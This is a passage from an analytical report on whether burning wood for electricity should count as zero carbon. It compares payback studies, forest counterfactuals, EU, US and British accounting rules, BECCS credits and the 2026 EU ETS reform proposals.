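emissions intensity = (supply-chain emissions + CO2 from carbon missing from the land) / electricity from the extra wood

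Carbon is "missing" if the land would have held it without the demand for pellets, so the figure includes growth that a harvest prevented. The intensity is negative if the demand leaves more extra carbon on the land than the supply chain emits. Stephenson and MacKay put gas power at 437 kg of CO2 equivalent per megawatt-hour (MWh) and coal power at 1,018 kg. If wood averages more than 437 kg over 40 years of continuous generation, its payback period against gas is longer than 40 years.

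| Source of the extra wood, and what would have happened otherwise | Over 40 years, kg per MWh | Over 100 years, kg per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Thick logging residues in Pacific Canada, left to rot | 677 | 425 |
| Natural forest, cut less | 1,270 to 3,988 | 766 to 5,174 |
| Pine plantation cut every 25 years, otherwise natural forest cut every 50 | −178 | 86 |
| The same plantation, otherwise natural forest never cut | 44 | 488 |
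| The same plantation, otherwise a cotton field | −2,082 | −293 |
| Plantation that the owner manages for higher yields, otherwise lower yields | −1,730 | −179 |
| Small trunks that paper and board mills would have used, and now replace with imports | 144 to 1,893 | 127 to 1,761 |

The highest figures are several times the CO2 released by burning the wood, because the model divides the forest's total carbon loss by the electricity from only the extra wood. Stephenson and MacKay deliberately included unlikely scenarios, so the table shows possible outcomes but not how often they occur.

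They concluded that Britain might meet its expected demand in 2020 with wood whose emissions were below 200 kg per MWh, the subsidy limit planned for that year, even counting all changes in forest carbon. But other wood could have passed the same limit while being worse for the climate than coal, because the official method, which came from the Renewable Energy Directive, left out changes in the carbon stock of forests that remained forests.

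### Sawdust, branches and whole trees

Bioenergy is easiest to justify when the wood would otherwise be burned as waste. The carbon reaches the air either way, so using the wood as fuel adds little beyond supply-chain emissions. For sawmill waste and roadside logging waste of this kind, Stephenson and MacKay calculated emissions of −17 to 121 kg per MWh.

Wood left in the forest releases its carbon more slowly than burned wood, especially if it is thick and the climate is cold. The Canadian residues in the table have a payback time against gas of somewhere between 40 and 100 years. Thick residues from the warmer southern United States came to between 100 and 400 kg per MWh over 40 years, which is already lower than gas.

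The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, reached a similar view of residues. Camia, Giuntoli and colleagues (2021), in *The use of woody biomass for energy production in the EU*, examined ways of supplying extra wood by collecting logging residues, planting new forest or converting natural forest to plantations. They sorted these into four payback classes:

- immediately or within two decades;
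- within three to five decades;
- probably not within five decades;
- after about a century, or never.

They also rated the risk to wildlife. They did no new modelling and took their carbon results largely from a 2014 review of earlier studies. Collecting fine branches and treetops rated well for both carbon and wildlife if enough was left behind to protect the soil and wildlife. Removing thick deadwood or low stumps rated badly for both, as did turning natural forest into plantations. *The quest for sustainable forest bioenergy* (Giuntoli and colleagues, 2022), a later peer-reviewed version, rated 24 pathways and classed eight as "lose-lose".

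Neither version rated the option of cutting more wood from existing forests, for example by felling trees younger. Camia and colleagues considered it already known that the carbon effect would be negative for a long time. Their ratings therefore give little guidance on the low-grade trunks and thinnings that make up about half of Drax's fuel.

Supporters of bioenergy stress how much of the fuel is waste. By-products and used wood made up 49 per cent of the wood burned for energy in the EU, according to Camia and colleagues, and at least 37 per cent came directly from forests. The other 14 per cent had no recorded origin but was probably forest wood too. Tree trunks made up roughly 20 per cent of the total. At least half of the trunks probably came from coppice, woodland that owners cut repeatedly and let regrow from the stumps.

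But some by-products would be used even if they weren't burned. Board and paper mills buy sawdust and small trunks, and have to find other material if a pellet mill outbids them. Camia and colleagues add that more demand for sawdust could lead sawmills to process more logs, which would mean felling more trees.

Stephenson and MacKay estimated that by 2020 North American loggers would burn 24 to 52 million dry tonnes of residues a year at the roadside, in principle enough to supply all of the 9 to 16 million tonnes of biomass that British power stations would need. But logging residues contain a lot of bark and minerals, which foul boilers, so some power stations need pellets made from trunks. In the southern United States, demand from pellet mills and board makers had already helped to raise the price of standing pine pulpwood by 10 per cent in a year, so this wood would not otherwise have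 gone to waste.

### One stand or a whole forest

A payback calculation for a single stand usually starts when loggers fell it, so it begins with a large carbon loss. Foresters object that other stands are growing in the same year. *The forest carbon debt illusion*, a report by the trade association Swedish Forest Industries, rejects the idea of a carbon debt in its title, although it acknowledges that the idea is firmly rooted in climate science. According to *Carbon debt from harvest of woody biomass* (2026), a New Zealand paper from the Bioeconomy Science Institute, the debt from that country's plantations could last 28 years at most, because the trees are grown for harvest and are ready to fell by then. The paper calls even that figure much too high because it treats each stand separately.

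*Applying a science-based systems perspective to dispel misconceptions about climate effects* (Cowie, Berndes and colleagues, 2021) gives the most thorough version of this argument. Its 28 authors reviewed the research, with some funding from IEA Bioenergy. They argue that studies of individual stands miss how the whole forest, the wood industry and the energy system respond to demand for bioenergy.

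They are right that a single stand can mislead, but studying a larger area doesn't make the debt disappear. Suppose each stand in the forty-stand forest described earlier gains 10 tonnes of CO2 a year. The forest gains 400 tonnes a year from growth and loses 400 to felling, and its stock averages 8,000 tonnes. Then suppose the owner starts selling to a pellet mill and fells the stands at 30 years instead of 40. After a transition, growth and felling are again 400 tonnes a year, but the stock has settled at 6,000 tonnes.

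Measurements taken after the transition will show a stable stock, but that stock is 2,000 tonnes lower than it would have been, and the gap remains for as long as the owner keeps felling at 30 years. Real trees don't grow at a constant rate, so the numbers would differ, but a real forest can also settle at a lower stock.

The British government accepts this reasoning. In a December 2025 consultation, quoted by Buchholz and Pritchard, it wrote that changes in management "can have negative carbon impacts even if forest carbon stocks are stable", but added that it had seen no robust evidence of a long-term effect. It still proposed requiring stable or rising stocks, a test that the forest in the example would pass once its stock had stabilised.

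Giasson and colleagues (2023), whose work Buchholz and Pritchard describe, modelled seven ways of managing a forest. The forest absorbed more carbon than it lost over 95 years under all seven, but the most intensive one caused higher emissions than business as usual over periods of 20 to 50 years.

Inventories of real forests have not settled the question. The British government cites a 2017 study by Dale and colleagues as "partial evidence" that forest management may be raising carbon stocks, but cautions that rising stocks alone do not show the effect of supplying more biomass. Aguilar and colleagues (2022) grouped all the private timberland within reach of each pellet mill. Buchholz and Pritchard object that this grouping can hide the effect if a mill buys mostly from one type of owner, as the three Drax mills they studied do.

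Inventory figures can also make pellet mills look worse than they are. Buchholz and Pritchard expect the carbon stock around those three mills to fall after 2030 with or without pellets, because the trees' ages are uneven. To isolate the mills' effect, researchers would need to compare similar owners who do and don't sell to them, or model the same forest with and without the mills.

Many studies also leave out soil carbon. Only 10 of the 84 life-cycle studies in an earlier survey of biomass pellets calculated it, according to the 2026 review. Removing wood can reduce soil carbon by about 3 to 30 per cent, depending on the site, the depth measured and how heavily loggers harvest.

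### A forest left alone, felled for timber or ploughed up

Much of the argument about scale is about the counterfactual. In Stephenson and MacKay's results, emissions from pellets made from a pine plantation felled every 25 years range from −2,082 to 44 kg per MWh over 40 years, depending on what the owner would otherwise have done with the land. The lowest figure assumes the owner would have ploughed up the plantation to grow cotton, and it leaves out any forest that farmers clear elsewhere to grow that cotton instead.

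If the owner would have kept the plantation but felled it less often, burning the extra wood was worse than burning coal over 40 years. Small changes in felling age matter too. In the scenario where the plantation would otherwise have become natural forest felled every 50 years, the carbon intensity rose from −178 to 461 kg per MWh when pellet demand also led the owner to fell the pines at 20 years instead of 25.

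Critics of bioenergy usually compare a harvested forest with one that keeps growing, which is reasonable for woodland that nobody would otherwise have cut. A study published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2015), an American campaign group, applied the British model to three mills in North Carolina and Virginia that supplied Drax, and concluded that electricity from additional hardwood harvests would exceed Britain's emission limit. That conclusion depends on the harvests being additional. If loggers would have felled the same trees for sawmills anyway and left the low-quality trunks behind, the right comparison is with wood rotting on the ground.

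Supporters more often assume that the land would have stayed in commercial use or that the owner would have cleared it. In a 2023 report that Buchholz and Pritchard quote, the British government wrote that a market for pellets may encourage owners to thin more often, which lowers the carbon stock. But the market may also, it said, make small trees valuable enough that owners keep their forests instead of converting them to crops.

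Cowie and colleagues call for a realistic reference case and accept that it varies with the forest, the local industry and what owners expect to sell. Their position allows for both long and short payback periods. It also means nobody can infer the reference case from the species of tree or the label on a shipment.

### Whether demand for pellets grows more trees

Some economists expect higher wood prices to increase the carbon in forests, because owners will plant more trees and look after them better. If they do, the climate benefit can be very large. In the British model, plantations managed for higher yields had net emissions of −1,730 kg per MWh over 40 years. If pellet mills instead take wood from paper and board mills, which then import replacements, net emissions can be as high as 1,893 kg per MWh.

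Buchholz and Pritchard left market responses out of their study, arguing that life-cycle standards give priority to natural science and that economic models add uncertainty and rely on simplified tree growth. These are good reasons to report a result without market effects, but they don't show that those effects are zero. Cowie and colleagues report that studies with an economic component find both gains and losses of forest carbon, depending on the place and how owners respond.

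The evidence so far gives little support to the most optimistic models. Modellers who find that wood cuts emissions often assume that demand for bioenergy leads people to plant new forests, but a review cited by Giuntoli and colleagues found no strong evidence that this had happened. Demand had probably led loggers in Canada and Sweden to remove more residues, and it might have been one reason why owners in the southern United States replaced semi-natural forest with plantations.

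Timing also weakens the optimistic view. Loggers can collect more branches or thin more stands within a few years, while a newly planted forest takes much longer to supply wood. Camia and colleagues add that measures to increase growth are often not very profitable, because owners wait so long for the return. Existing trees therefore supply most of the wood when demand rises quickly, even if the higher demand eventually leads to more planting.

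The payback classes in the Joint Research Centre's review exclude market effects. Camia and colleagues warn that the results apply to a relatively small quantity of extra bioenergy. A policy that raises demand across a continent could have quite different effects.

### Coal, gas or wind

The Joint Research Centre estimated that burning wood in the EU released 350 to 380 million tonnes of CO2 in 2015 and avoided 250 to 270 million tonnes of greenhouse gases from fossil fuels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission study highlights need to improve data on woody biomass*. For that year's wood to break even, forest growth or avoided decay would have had to make up the difference of roughly 100 million tonnes.

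Even that calculation assumes that wood replaced fossil fuels. Giuntoli and colleagues argue that in Europe wood is more likely to replace other renewables, because governments have binding renewable energy targets. A country that burned less wood would have to build more wind or solar power to meet its target. They write that wood never reaches payback when compared with those renewables.

The choice of comparison is only partly a value judgement. It depends partly on which power stations would have run if Drax had not, which is a factual question even though nobody can observe the answer directly. A government also has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether to compare wood with the wind farms or insulation it could have bought with the same subsidy.

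Cowie and colleagues defend wood partly because it can supply power when there is little wind or sun. That makes gas a fairer comparison than the grid-wide average that Buchholz and Pritchard used. They reply that British wood plants have been running steadily, not as backup, and that batteries increasingly compete for the backup role.

The British grid no longer uses coal, and Drax's new contract may strengthen the case for comparing its wood with gas. If the station generates much less from 2027 and runs mainly when wind power is scarce, its wood will more often replace gas.

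### By 2050 or within a century

The European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC), which brings together Europe's national science academies, argued in its January 2021 statement *Climate impact of woody biomass* that a renewable technology must lower CO2 in the air soon enough to help meet the Paris Agreement's targets. Some critics of bioenergy want a definite time limit. According to Cowie and colleagues, Norton and co-authors (2019), writing for EASAC, would support forest bioenergy only if it reduced CO2 in the air within about ten years.

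Cowie and colleagues reject the ten-year test. They point out that the Paris Agreement aims to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and that the IPCC's scenarios limit total emissions without setting a payback period for each technology. They also argue that other climate investments, such as battery factories and railways, can raise emissions at first.

They are right that there is no scientific reason to choose ten years in particular. The comparison with a railway is weaker, because most of the emissions from building a railway come before it opens, while a power station takes on a new carbon debt with every load of wood. A global balance after 2050 also does not remove the earlier deadlines that governments such as Britain's have set in law.

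The 2026 review reports that many large-scale, long-term studies find payback periods under 100 years, and describes this as compatible with national climate targets. That is too generous, because wood burned in 2026 with a 60-year payback period would still carry a carbon debt in 2085.

Lengthening the accounting period from 40 to 100 years lowers the estimated emissions from some wood and raises them for other wood. In Stephenson and MacKay's table, Canadian residues fall from 677 to 425 kg per MWh, because the wood would have rotted by then anyway. Pellets from a pine plantation that would otherwise have become uncut natural forest rise from 44 to 488 kg, because the natural forest grows slowly at first but ends up holding more carbon than the plantation. These pellets emit less than gas over 40 years but more over 100, which a single payback period cannot show.

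The risk of crossing a tipping point, such as large-scale permafrost thaw, is a reason to give more weight to early emissions. Cowie and colleagues cite a study that found a low probability of crossing one in the global climate system if warming stays within 2°C. They accept that the thresholds are uncertain and that assessments should include the risk, but they would not tie the timing of emission cuts to any particular threshold.

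### What both sides accept

Cowie and colleagues write that forest bioenergy "should not be assumed to be carbon neutral by default". EASAC's scientists also allow that wood may not help the climate, since they ask whether and when it can. Both sides accept that the answer depends on changes in the carbon stored on the land as well as emissions from burning, and that it varies with the source of the wood.

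This leaves room to disagree about the same evidence. *New European Commission research reveals bioenergy's bleak impact on forests* (2021), from the campaign group Fern, stressed that the Joint Research Centre had rated only two of 24 practices as neutral or positive. The industry association Bioenergy Europe welcomed the same review, according to Bioenergy Insight's *Bioenergy Europe welcomes report on sustainability of woody biomass for energy*. It emphasised the 49 per cent share of by-products and the finding that the EU's sustainability criteria could minimise harm if governments enforced them well. Neither number settles the argument, because the 24 practices are not weighted by how much wood each supplies, and the share of by-products doesn't measure the effect of the remaining wood.

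Several of the disputes are factual, and better evidence could narrow them. Researchers could ask plantation owners in Louisiana whether they would thin their pines without a pellet mill nearby, and check the answers against what similar owners do elsewhere. They could also test whether planting rises after a mill opens, and use electricity market records to estimate which power plants run when Drax does not.

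Evidence cannot determine how much extra warming before 2050 is acceptable in exchange for less later, or how much wildlife a society should give up for either. Camia and colleagues say that no amount of research will settle such ethical disagreements, and they had to take a position themselves when they rated the risks to wildlife. Citing the precautionary principle, they declined to weigh possible long-term climate benefits for wildlife against immediate damage to a forest.

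## Comparing the reforms

Most proposals for reforming the zero for burned wood fit one formula:

CO2 counted = CO2 from the chimney × assessment factor

Zero-rating sets the factor at 0, while treating wood like coal would set it at 1. Reformers disagree about who should set the factor and on what evidence. Some would leave it at 0 and change the subsidies or the records instead. For each kind of reform, the table gives answers to the four questions about an exemption, with the first two combined in one column.

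| Reform | Does another account count the carbon, and does it bind anyone? | Is the CO2 recorded? | What brings it back under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter conditions (RED III) | The land sector, which binds governments for EU forests only | Yes, for plants in the ETS | Failing the criteria |
| Less subsidy | As before | As before | Nothing; the operator only loses income |
| Separate reporting (GHG Protocol) | The company's own land figures, under a voluntary standard | Yes | Missing data on land or life cycle |
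| A factor for each source of wood (US, unfinished) | The factor itself includes the forest | Yes | A factor above zero |
| Full count with credits | The operator pays unless it proves a credit | Yes | Nothing needs to, because the CO2 starts under the rule |

### Stricter conditions

RED III still counts wood burning as zero carbon but lets less wood qualify. RED II had protected primary forest mainly from farmers growing fuel crops. Under RED III, the country of harvest must also have rules that keep loggers out of primary and old-growth forests, protect vulnerable soils, limit large clear-cuts and leave dead wood behind. If the country has no such rules, the operator must show that managers of the sourcing area meet the same standards.

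RED III also links the zero rating to the land-sector account. EU governments must ensure that using wood from their own forests for energy is consistent with their land-sector targets. They also had to estimate in their national energy and climate plans how much wood they could supply. These requirements improve the answer to the second question for wood grown in the EU, but not for imported wood, which has no equivalent check. Even for EU wood, a power station cannot use a national plan to determine which wood to refuse.

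The greenhouse gas saving test has become stricter too. Plants of at least 10 MW that opened between 2021 and November 2023 must save 80 per cent from 2030, up from 70 per cent. Plants from before 2021 must reach 80 per cent once they have run for 15 years, with a final deadline at the end of 2029. But the test still counts the CO2 from burning as zero, so the higher threshold mostly affects emissions from dryers, mills and ships. It can even encourage pellet mills to burn more wood. In the earlier example of a 40 per cent efficient plant, pellets from a mill that dries with wood and buys grid electricity save 73 per cent and would fail. If the mill also generates its electricity from wood, the saving rises to 89 per cent and the pellets pass.

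Governments had until May 2025 to write RED III into national law, and some plants with long-term support can use older criteria until the end of 2030. It is therefore too early to tell from harvest figures whether the new conditions have changed which forests supply Europe's power stations.

### Less subsidy

RED III also restricts what governments may pay for. They may not grant or renew support for electricity from forest biomass in plants that produce only electricity, with three exceptions:

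- plants in regions that depend on coal and have an EU-approved transition plan;
- plants that capture and store their CO2;
- plants in the EU's outermost regions, such as French Guiana, for a limited period.

The ban does not apply to plants that also supply useful heat, and existing support contracts continue. Many wood-burning plants in northern Europe supply district heating, so the ban covers much less wood than one might expect from its wording.

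A second ban prohibits governments from giving direct financial support for burning saw logs, veneer logs, stumps, roots or "industrial grade roundwood". The last category covers trunks that a mill could use, but each government decides which trunks are too small, crooked or knotty for its own industry. A government can therefore keep subsidising the burning of low-grade trunks, the most disputed part of the fuel, by defining them as unsuitable for any other use.

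Some countries have gone further. The Netherlands stopped new subsidies for low-temperature heat from wood in 2022. Japan ended support for new plants of 10 MW or more that burn mainly imported wood from the 2026 financial year. South Korea announced in December 2024 that new biomass plants would no longer earn renewable energy certificates, and that it would reduce support for existing plants, fastest for state-owned ones. It kept support for leftover wood from Korean forests. All three protected at least some existing contracts, so wood use will fall slowly.

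Subsidy cuts probably have the most direct effect on how much wood people burn. Drax's emissions should fall when its smaller subsidy contract starts in 2027, though nobody can check that forecast against fuel deliveries yet. But subsidy cuts don't change the rule that counts emissions from burning wood as zero. At EU permit prices, that rule was worth about as much to Drax in 2025 as its subsidy, so a government that ends the subsidy but keeps the rule removes only about half of the support.

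Pellet producers can also look for other buyers. Drax already sells pellets in Asia, so the limits in Japan and South Korea affect what happens to wood that Europe no longer buys.

### Reporting the CO2 in full

The GHG Protocol writes the voluntary standards that most large companies use to report their emissions. Its *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance*, published in 2026, states that CO2 emissions from biogenic products "are not zero" and that companies cannot assume such products are carbon neutral.

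A company that burns wood must calculate the CO2 at the point of combustion. It may report this CO2 separately from its main inventory if it also reports all the wood's life-cycle emissions, including the yearly change in carbon stocks on the land that supplied it, and any land carbon leakage that the standard requires. Leakage is carbon lost elsewhere because the company's demand displaces other production. If the company doesn't meet both requirements, the CO2 goes into its main inventory. If Drax had reported under this rule in 2025 and not met them, its reported direct emissions would have been 14.4 million tonnes instead of 0.3 million.

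The GHG Protocol lets a company leave out the CO2 from burning wood only after showing the land figures, which turns the IPCC's reasoning into a test that the company can fail. The ETS requires an operator to have a certificate for the wood, but the operator never has to report what happened to the forest's carbon.

The standard also has weaknesses. The yearly change in carbon stocks leaves out growth that the harvest prevented. Companies need only trace wood to its country of origin, which may be too coarse to detect a loss around one mill. They also report CO2 from biogenic waste separately whether or not they meet the two conditions, which gives them an incentive to classify their wood as waste.

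The standard does not make any company pay for CO2. A short box in it tells policymakers to set their own policies for biogenic CO2 at the smokestack and for land use. Better records would make such policies easier to write, but there is no evidence yet that the records have changed what anyone burns.

### A factor for each source of wood

The United States came closest to calculating an assessment factor. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that large new or rebuilt plants would need permits for their greenhouse gases, and it treated CO2 from wood the same as CO2 from any other source. Forest owners objected. In July 2011 the EPA deferred the requirement for biogenic CO2 for three years while it studied the science.

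Environmental groups sued, and in July 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against the deferral in *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA*. The EPA had argued, among other things, that an agency may tackle a problem one step at a time. The majority replied that the EPA had to explain what full compliance with the law would require, so that a court could judge whether the deferral was a step towards it. The majority also found that the EPA had failed to justify exempting every source when a narrower exemption might have been enough. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, went further and wrote that the Clean Air Act gave the agency no power to exempt biogenic CO2 at all.

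The ruling had little practical effect because the deferral was due to expire in July 2014, and a month before that the Supreme Court narrowed the whole permit programme in another case. The EU's General Court accepted counting wood burning as zero carbon because the legislature had chosen to do so, whereas in the American case an agency had created the exemption and had to defend it under a law that contained none.

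Meanwhile the EPA published a draft of its accounting framework in 2011 and a revision in 2014. The framework multiplied the CO2 from the chimney by a factor that combined forest growth, avoided decay, changes in carbon at the harvest site and effects on other land. The factor could be below 0 if demand for the wood added carbon to the land, or above 1 if the land lost more than the chimney emitted. The agency's scientific advisers agreed in 2012 that it could not assume all biomass was carbon neutral. But they criticised the draft for comparing forests with a fixed starting point instead of estimating how the forests would have developed without the demand for wood.

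The agency never settled which baseline and period to use. Walker and colleagues' results for Massachusetts show how much the choice of period matters. The next table converts the share of carbon that the land regained in their main scenario into a factor, then uses it to calculate a plant's permit cost, assuming emissions of one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and a permit price of €90.

| Years allowed for regrowth | Carbon regained | Factor | Permit cost per MWh |
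|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.89 | €80 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.70 | €63 |
| 30 | 47% | 0.53 | €48 |
| 50 | 53% | 0.47 | €42 |
| 90 | 65% | 0.35 | €32 |

Every row has the same forest and harvest, but the cost in the first row is two and a half times the cost in the last because the rows allow different periods for regrowth. None of these periods gives a factor of zero. Scientists can estimate the regrowth, but someone has to decide how many years to allow.

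Congress then took the decision away from the EPA's scientists. Since 2017 its annual spending laws have required the EPA and the energy and agriculture departments to adopt policies that reflect the carbon neutrality of forest bioenergy, provided that using wood for energy does not cause owners to convert forest to other uses. In April 2018 the EPA announced that it would treat CO2 from burning wood from managed forests as carbon neutral in future rules for power stations and factories. The EPA had worked on a measured factor for seven years, but it ended up with an exemption by definition. The exemption's only condition concerns land use, so an owner can log a forest far more heavily than before and still meet it.

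Massachusetts showed that an assessment can work once a regulator chooses a period over which to count emissions. In 2012, after Walker and colleagues' study, the state began to require wood-burning plants seeking renewable energy credits to emit at most half as much as a new gas plant over 20 years, with forest carbon included. Plants also had to be 50 per cent efficient to earn half credits and 60 per cent efficient to earn full ones. The power stations in the study were far less efficient than that, so the rule excluded them. Developers had proposed three large wood-fired stations in the west of the state, and none had opened by 2025. The rule was not the only reason, since local opposition and cheap gas also counted against them.

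### Counting at the chimney

Searchinger and his co-authors proposed starting with a factor of 1 and subtracting credits for additional growth or for waste that would soon have rotted. The main change is that under a full count the operator pays unless it can show that the land is better off or that the wood was waste, whereas zero-rating leaves critics to show that a forest is worse off.

Besides the difficulty of estimating additional growth, another practical objection is that wood would need more permits than coal. Without a credit, an operator that can burn either would have a reason to go back to coal, even if the wood would have repaid its carbon debt within 20 years. This is a serious problem in countries that still burn coal, such as Poland, but not in Britain.

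Paper mills and sawmills burn large amounts of their own bark and sawdust, and would have to document that they had no better use for this material. Regulators could reduce the paperwork by setting standard factors, say 0.1 for bark and 0.8 for trunks. These factors would still depend on categories, so sellers would try to get their trunks classified as bark. But they would be better than a single zero, because regulators could base them on measurements and revise them.

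Credits for forest growth could also cause double counting. If demand for pellets leads an owner to plant more trees, the extra growth counts towards the government's land-sector target. If the power station also receives a credit for that growth, it and the government both use the same tonne to justify emissions. The Commission's objection to double counting is a weak reason not to charge for wood, but it would be a good reason to adjust the land-sector account whenever a regulator grants such a credit.

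Legislators would also have to decide how many permits to issue. If they added wood to the ETS without raising the cap, the price of permits would jump. If they raised the cap by all the CO2 from wood, total emissions might not fall at first, though operators would start paying for permits to burn wood. Wood might shift to small plants and household stoves, which would still burn it without a permit unless legislators also stopped counting wood as zero carbon in the new trading system for heating and transport fuels.

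No large carbon market charges for wood in this way, so there is no direct evidence of how operators and forest owners would respond.

### How a zero becomes a negative number

When a BECCS plant stores the CO2 from wood, emissions accounts record a negative number, and the reason lies in the zero.

Suppose that a plant's wood gives off 1,000 kg of CO2. The zero assumes that the land takes back 1,000 kg, over and above what it would have absorbed anyway. If the plant stores 900 kg and releases 100, the same assumption gives 100 − 1,000 = −900 kg. A coal plant with the same equipment would report +100 kg, since no tree had taken the carbon out of the air. The general formula is:

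net CO2 = CO2 released − extra CO2 that the land takes up

The table applies it to three forests. It leaves out emissions from the supply chain and the energy that the capture equipment uses.

| Share of the wood's CO2 that the land takes back | Net CO2 without capture | Net CO2 with 90% capture | Recorded with capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 kg | −900 kg | −900 kg |
| Half | +500 kg | −400 kg | −900 kg |
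| None | +1,000 kg | +100 kg | −900 kg |

Capture improves the real result by 900 kg in every row. But the account still overstates the result by 500 kg in the second row and 1,000 kg in the third, the same amounts as without capture, because storing the CO2 does not correct an error about the forest.

The error matters more when someone sells the negative emissions as a credit. If a cement maker uses the 900 kg credit to offset 900 kg of fossil CO2, the combined emissions are 0, +500 or +1,000 kg, the same as for burning the wood without capture. The cement maker's emissions cancel the benefit of storage.

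Timing causes a similar problem. Even with carbon capture, the Drax pellets that Buchholz and Pritchard studied would not reach payback until about 2053, but a plant would start earning credits for them in its first year. For sawdust or branches that people would otherwise have burned, the land's share is close to 100 per cent from the start, and the recorded figure is roughly right apart from supply-chain emissions.

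### The Commission's July 2026 proposal

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU ETS for the years after 2030. The main changes listed in the memorandum to its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) do not include ending or narrowing the zero rating for biomass. The proposal would instead bring negative emissions into the carbon market.

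The Commission would buy permanent removals, meaning CO2 taken out of the air and stored underground, from BECCS plants and from machines that capture CO2 directly from the air. For each tonne it planned to buy, it would add one permit to the cap. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the total is 250 million tonnes, and the removals must take place in the EU and be certified under EU rules.

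A company could also use its own BECCS to cancel its fossil emissions, but only down to zero. A paper mill that burns both gas and bark could store the CO2 from the bark and hand in fewer permits for the gas. The Commission would reduce its purchases to match, so that the company's use did not add to the 250 million tonnes. A power station that burns only wood has almost no fossil emissions to cancel, so it would have to sell its removals to the Commission.

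Trees do not qualify as permanent removals under the proposal. The European Commission explains that carbon stored in nature would need long-term monitoring and someone legally liable if it escaped. This rule is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the treatment of BECCS, whose credits also depend on forest growth. Without that growth, the plant has only avoided part of an emission. The operator must monitor the CO2 underground and hand in permits if it leaks, but nobody has to hand in permits if the forest does not grow back.

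Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) accept that engineers can measure stored CO2 well. But *Out of balance*, their assessment for the German research organisation Öko-Institut, points out that the removals are uncertain, while the 250 million extra permits are certain. The Commission would pay for the removals by auctioning those permits, plus another 10 million from within the cap. In the Commission's own modelling, BECCS costs €171 a tonne in 2030, falling to €148 by 2040.

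At €90 a permit, 260 million permits would raise €23.4 billion, enough to buy between 137 and 158 million tonnes of BECCS removals. Companies would have received extra permits for 250 million tonnes, of which roughly 90 to 115 million would not be matched by removals. Funding removals for all 250 million tonnes would require a permit price of between €142 and €164. Permit prices may well rise in the 2030s, but Graichen and colleagues think the Commission will probably need more money. They also warn that BECCS plants will increase pressure on biomass supplies and may draw wood away from uses such as building materials.

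Ei polteta tulevaisuutta's *Open letter* (2026), from a Finnish campaign against burning wood, asks legislators to reject the credits altogether. Stockholm Exergi is building a plant in Sweden to capture 800,000 tonnes a year, at a cost the letter puts at €300 a tonne or more. Swedish state aid of about €1.7 billion over 15 years and an EU grant of €180 million come to about €157 for each tonne captured in that time. Microsoft's promise to buy more than €1 billion of credits would add at least €83 a tonne, if it covers the same period. The total is below €300 but well above the price of a permit. The letter also objects that EU accounting rules leave out the soil carbon lost in harvesting and the growth that a felled forest would have had. This objection is more basic because cheaper equipment would not answer it.

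Others welcome the plan. *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (Dwyer, 2026) quotes Ottmar Edenhofer, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who called it "an important step" that gives investors in removals a credible long-term framework. The EU will probably need removals to balance the last emissions from farming and heavy industry, which is a reason to pay for storage. The Commission could do so without issuing a new permit for every tonne, at least until it can verify the forest's part of the calculation.

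### Ending the exemption for waste incinerators

The same proposal would end another exemption by category. Annex I of the ETS directive leaves out plants that burn municipal waste, although they emit around 40 million tonnes of fossil CO2 a year, mainly from plastic. Some of them have had to monitor and report their emissions since 2024 without handing in permits. They would have to hand in permits for 25 per cent of their emissions in 2031, 50 per cent in 2032, 75 per cent in 2033 and 100 per cent from 2034. Governments could opt out until 2035 if they met two of three conditions, one of which is having an equivalent carbon tax.

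The zero rating would still reduce what incinerators pay, because municipal waste also contains paper, food and wood, and operators pay only for the fossil share under the existing method for mixed fuels. The Commission intends to review the monitoring rules before it applies them to incinerators, so the details could change.

Charging incinerators might lead councils to send more waste to landfill, where it gives off methane as it rots. The Commission would therefore make landfill operators report their emissions too, and would later consider whether they should pay. This is a good way to end an exemption because officials collect data first, phase in the charge, and monitor the neighbouring category that is still exempt.

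The change also shows when it is sound to count emissions as zero. Some factories capture CO2 and turn it into products such as plastics, which release it again when burned. At present the factory generally has to hand in permits for the CO2 it captures. Once incinerators are in the ETS, the proposal would require permits from the incinerator instead. The European Commission justifies this by noting that carbon pricing would then cover most of the stages at which the carbon can escape. The factory's zero would depend on somebody else paying for the same carbon. Forest owners pay nothing for the carbon in wood, so the zero at a wood-burning power station does not meet that standard.

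### Where the negotiations stand

The European Parliament's environment committee adopted its position on 7 December 2026 by 54 votes to 31, with two abstentions, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026) reported. The committee wants to include carbon removals in the ETS from 2029, two years earlier than the Commission. It would also start charging waste incinerators a year earlier, in 2030, but would phase in the charge more gradually, from 10 per cent of emissions that year to 100 per cent in 2035. EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026) sets out these and the committee's other changes, none of which concerns the rule that counts wood burning as zero carbon.

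The full Parliament should vote later in December. The result is uncertain because part of the centre-right opposes the deal, according to Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026). National governments, meeting in the Council, still have to agree on their own position before they negotiate with the Parliament. The EU institutions aim to reach a final agreement in the first quarter of 2027.

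### Linking the British and EU markets

Britain and the EU finished negotiating a link between their carbon markets on 20 November 2026 and plan to start it on 1 January 2028, Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) reported. Operators will then be able to use permits from either market in both, including for their 2027 emissions. Britain will drop the minimum price at its permit auctions.

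Linking the British and EU carbon markets will not make wood-burning plants that report zero emissions buy permits, but it could still raise their income. British permits have traded below EU ones, and linking should bring the two prices together. If the British price rises by £10 a tonne, a gas plant that emits 400 kg per megawatt-hour pays £4 more for each megawatt-hour it generates. Gas plants often set the price of electricity in Britain, so Drax could earn more on the power it sells without subsidy, while its own carbon costs would hardly change.

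With the link, each side's exemptions would also affect the other. When a British plant switches from gas to wood, it leaves permits unused, and after 2028 a steelmaker in Germany could use them. If the UK ETS still set no sustainability criteria for solid wood, British plants could free up permits in the shared market by burning wood that an EU operator would have to treat as fossil fuel.

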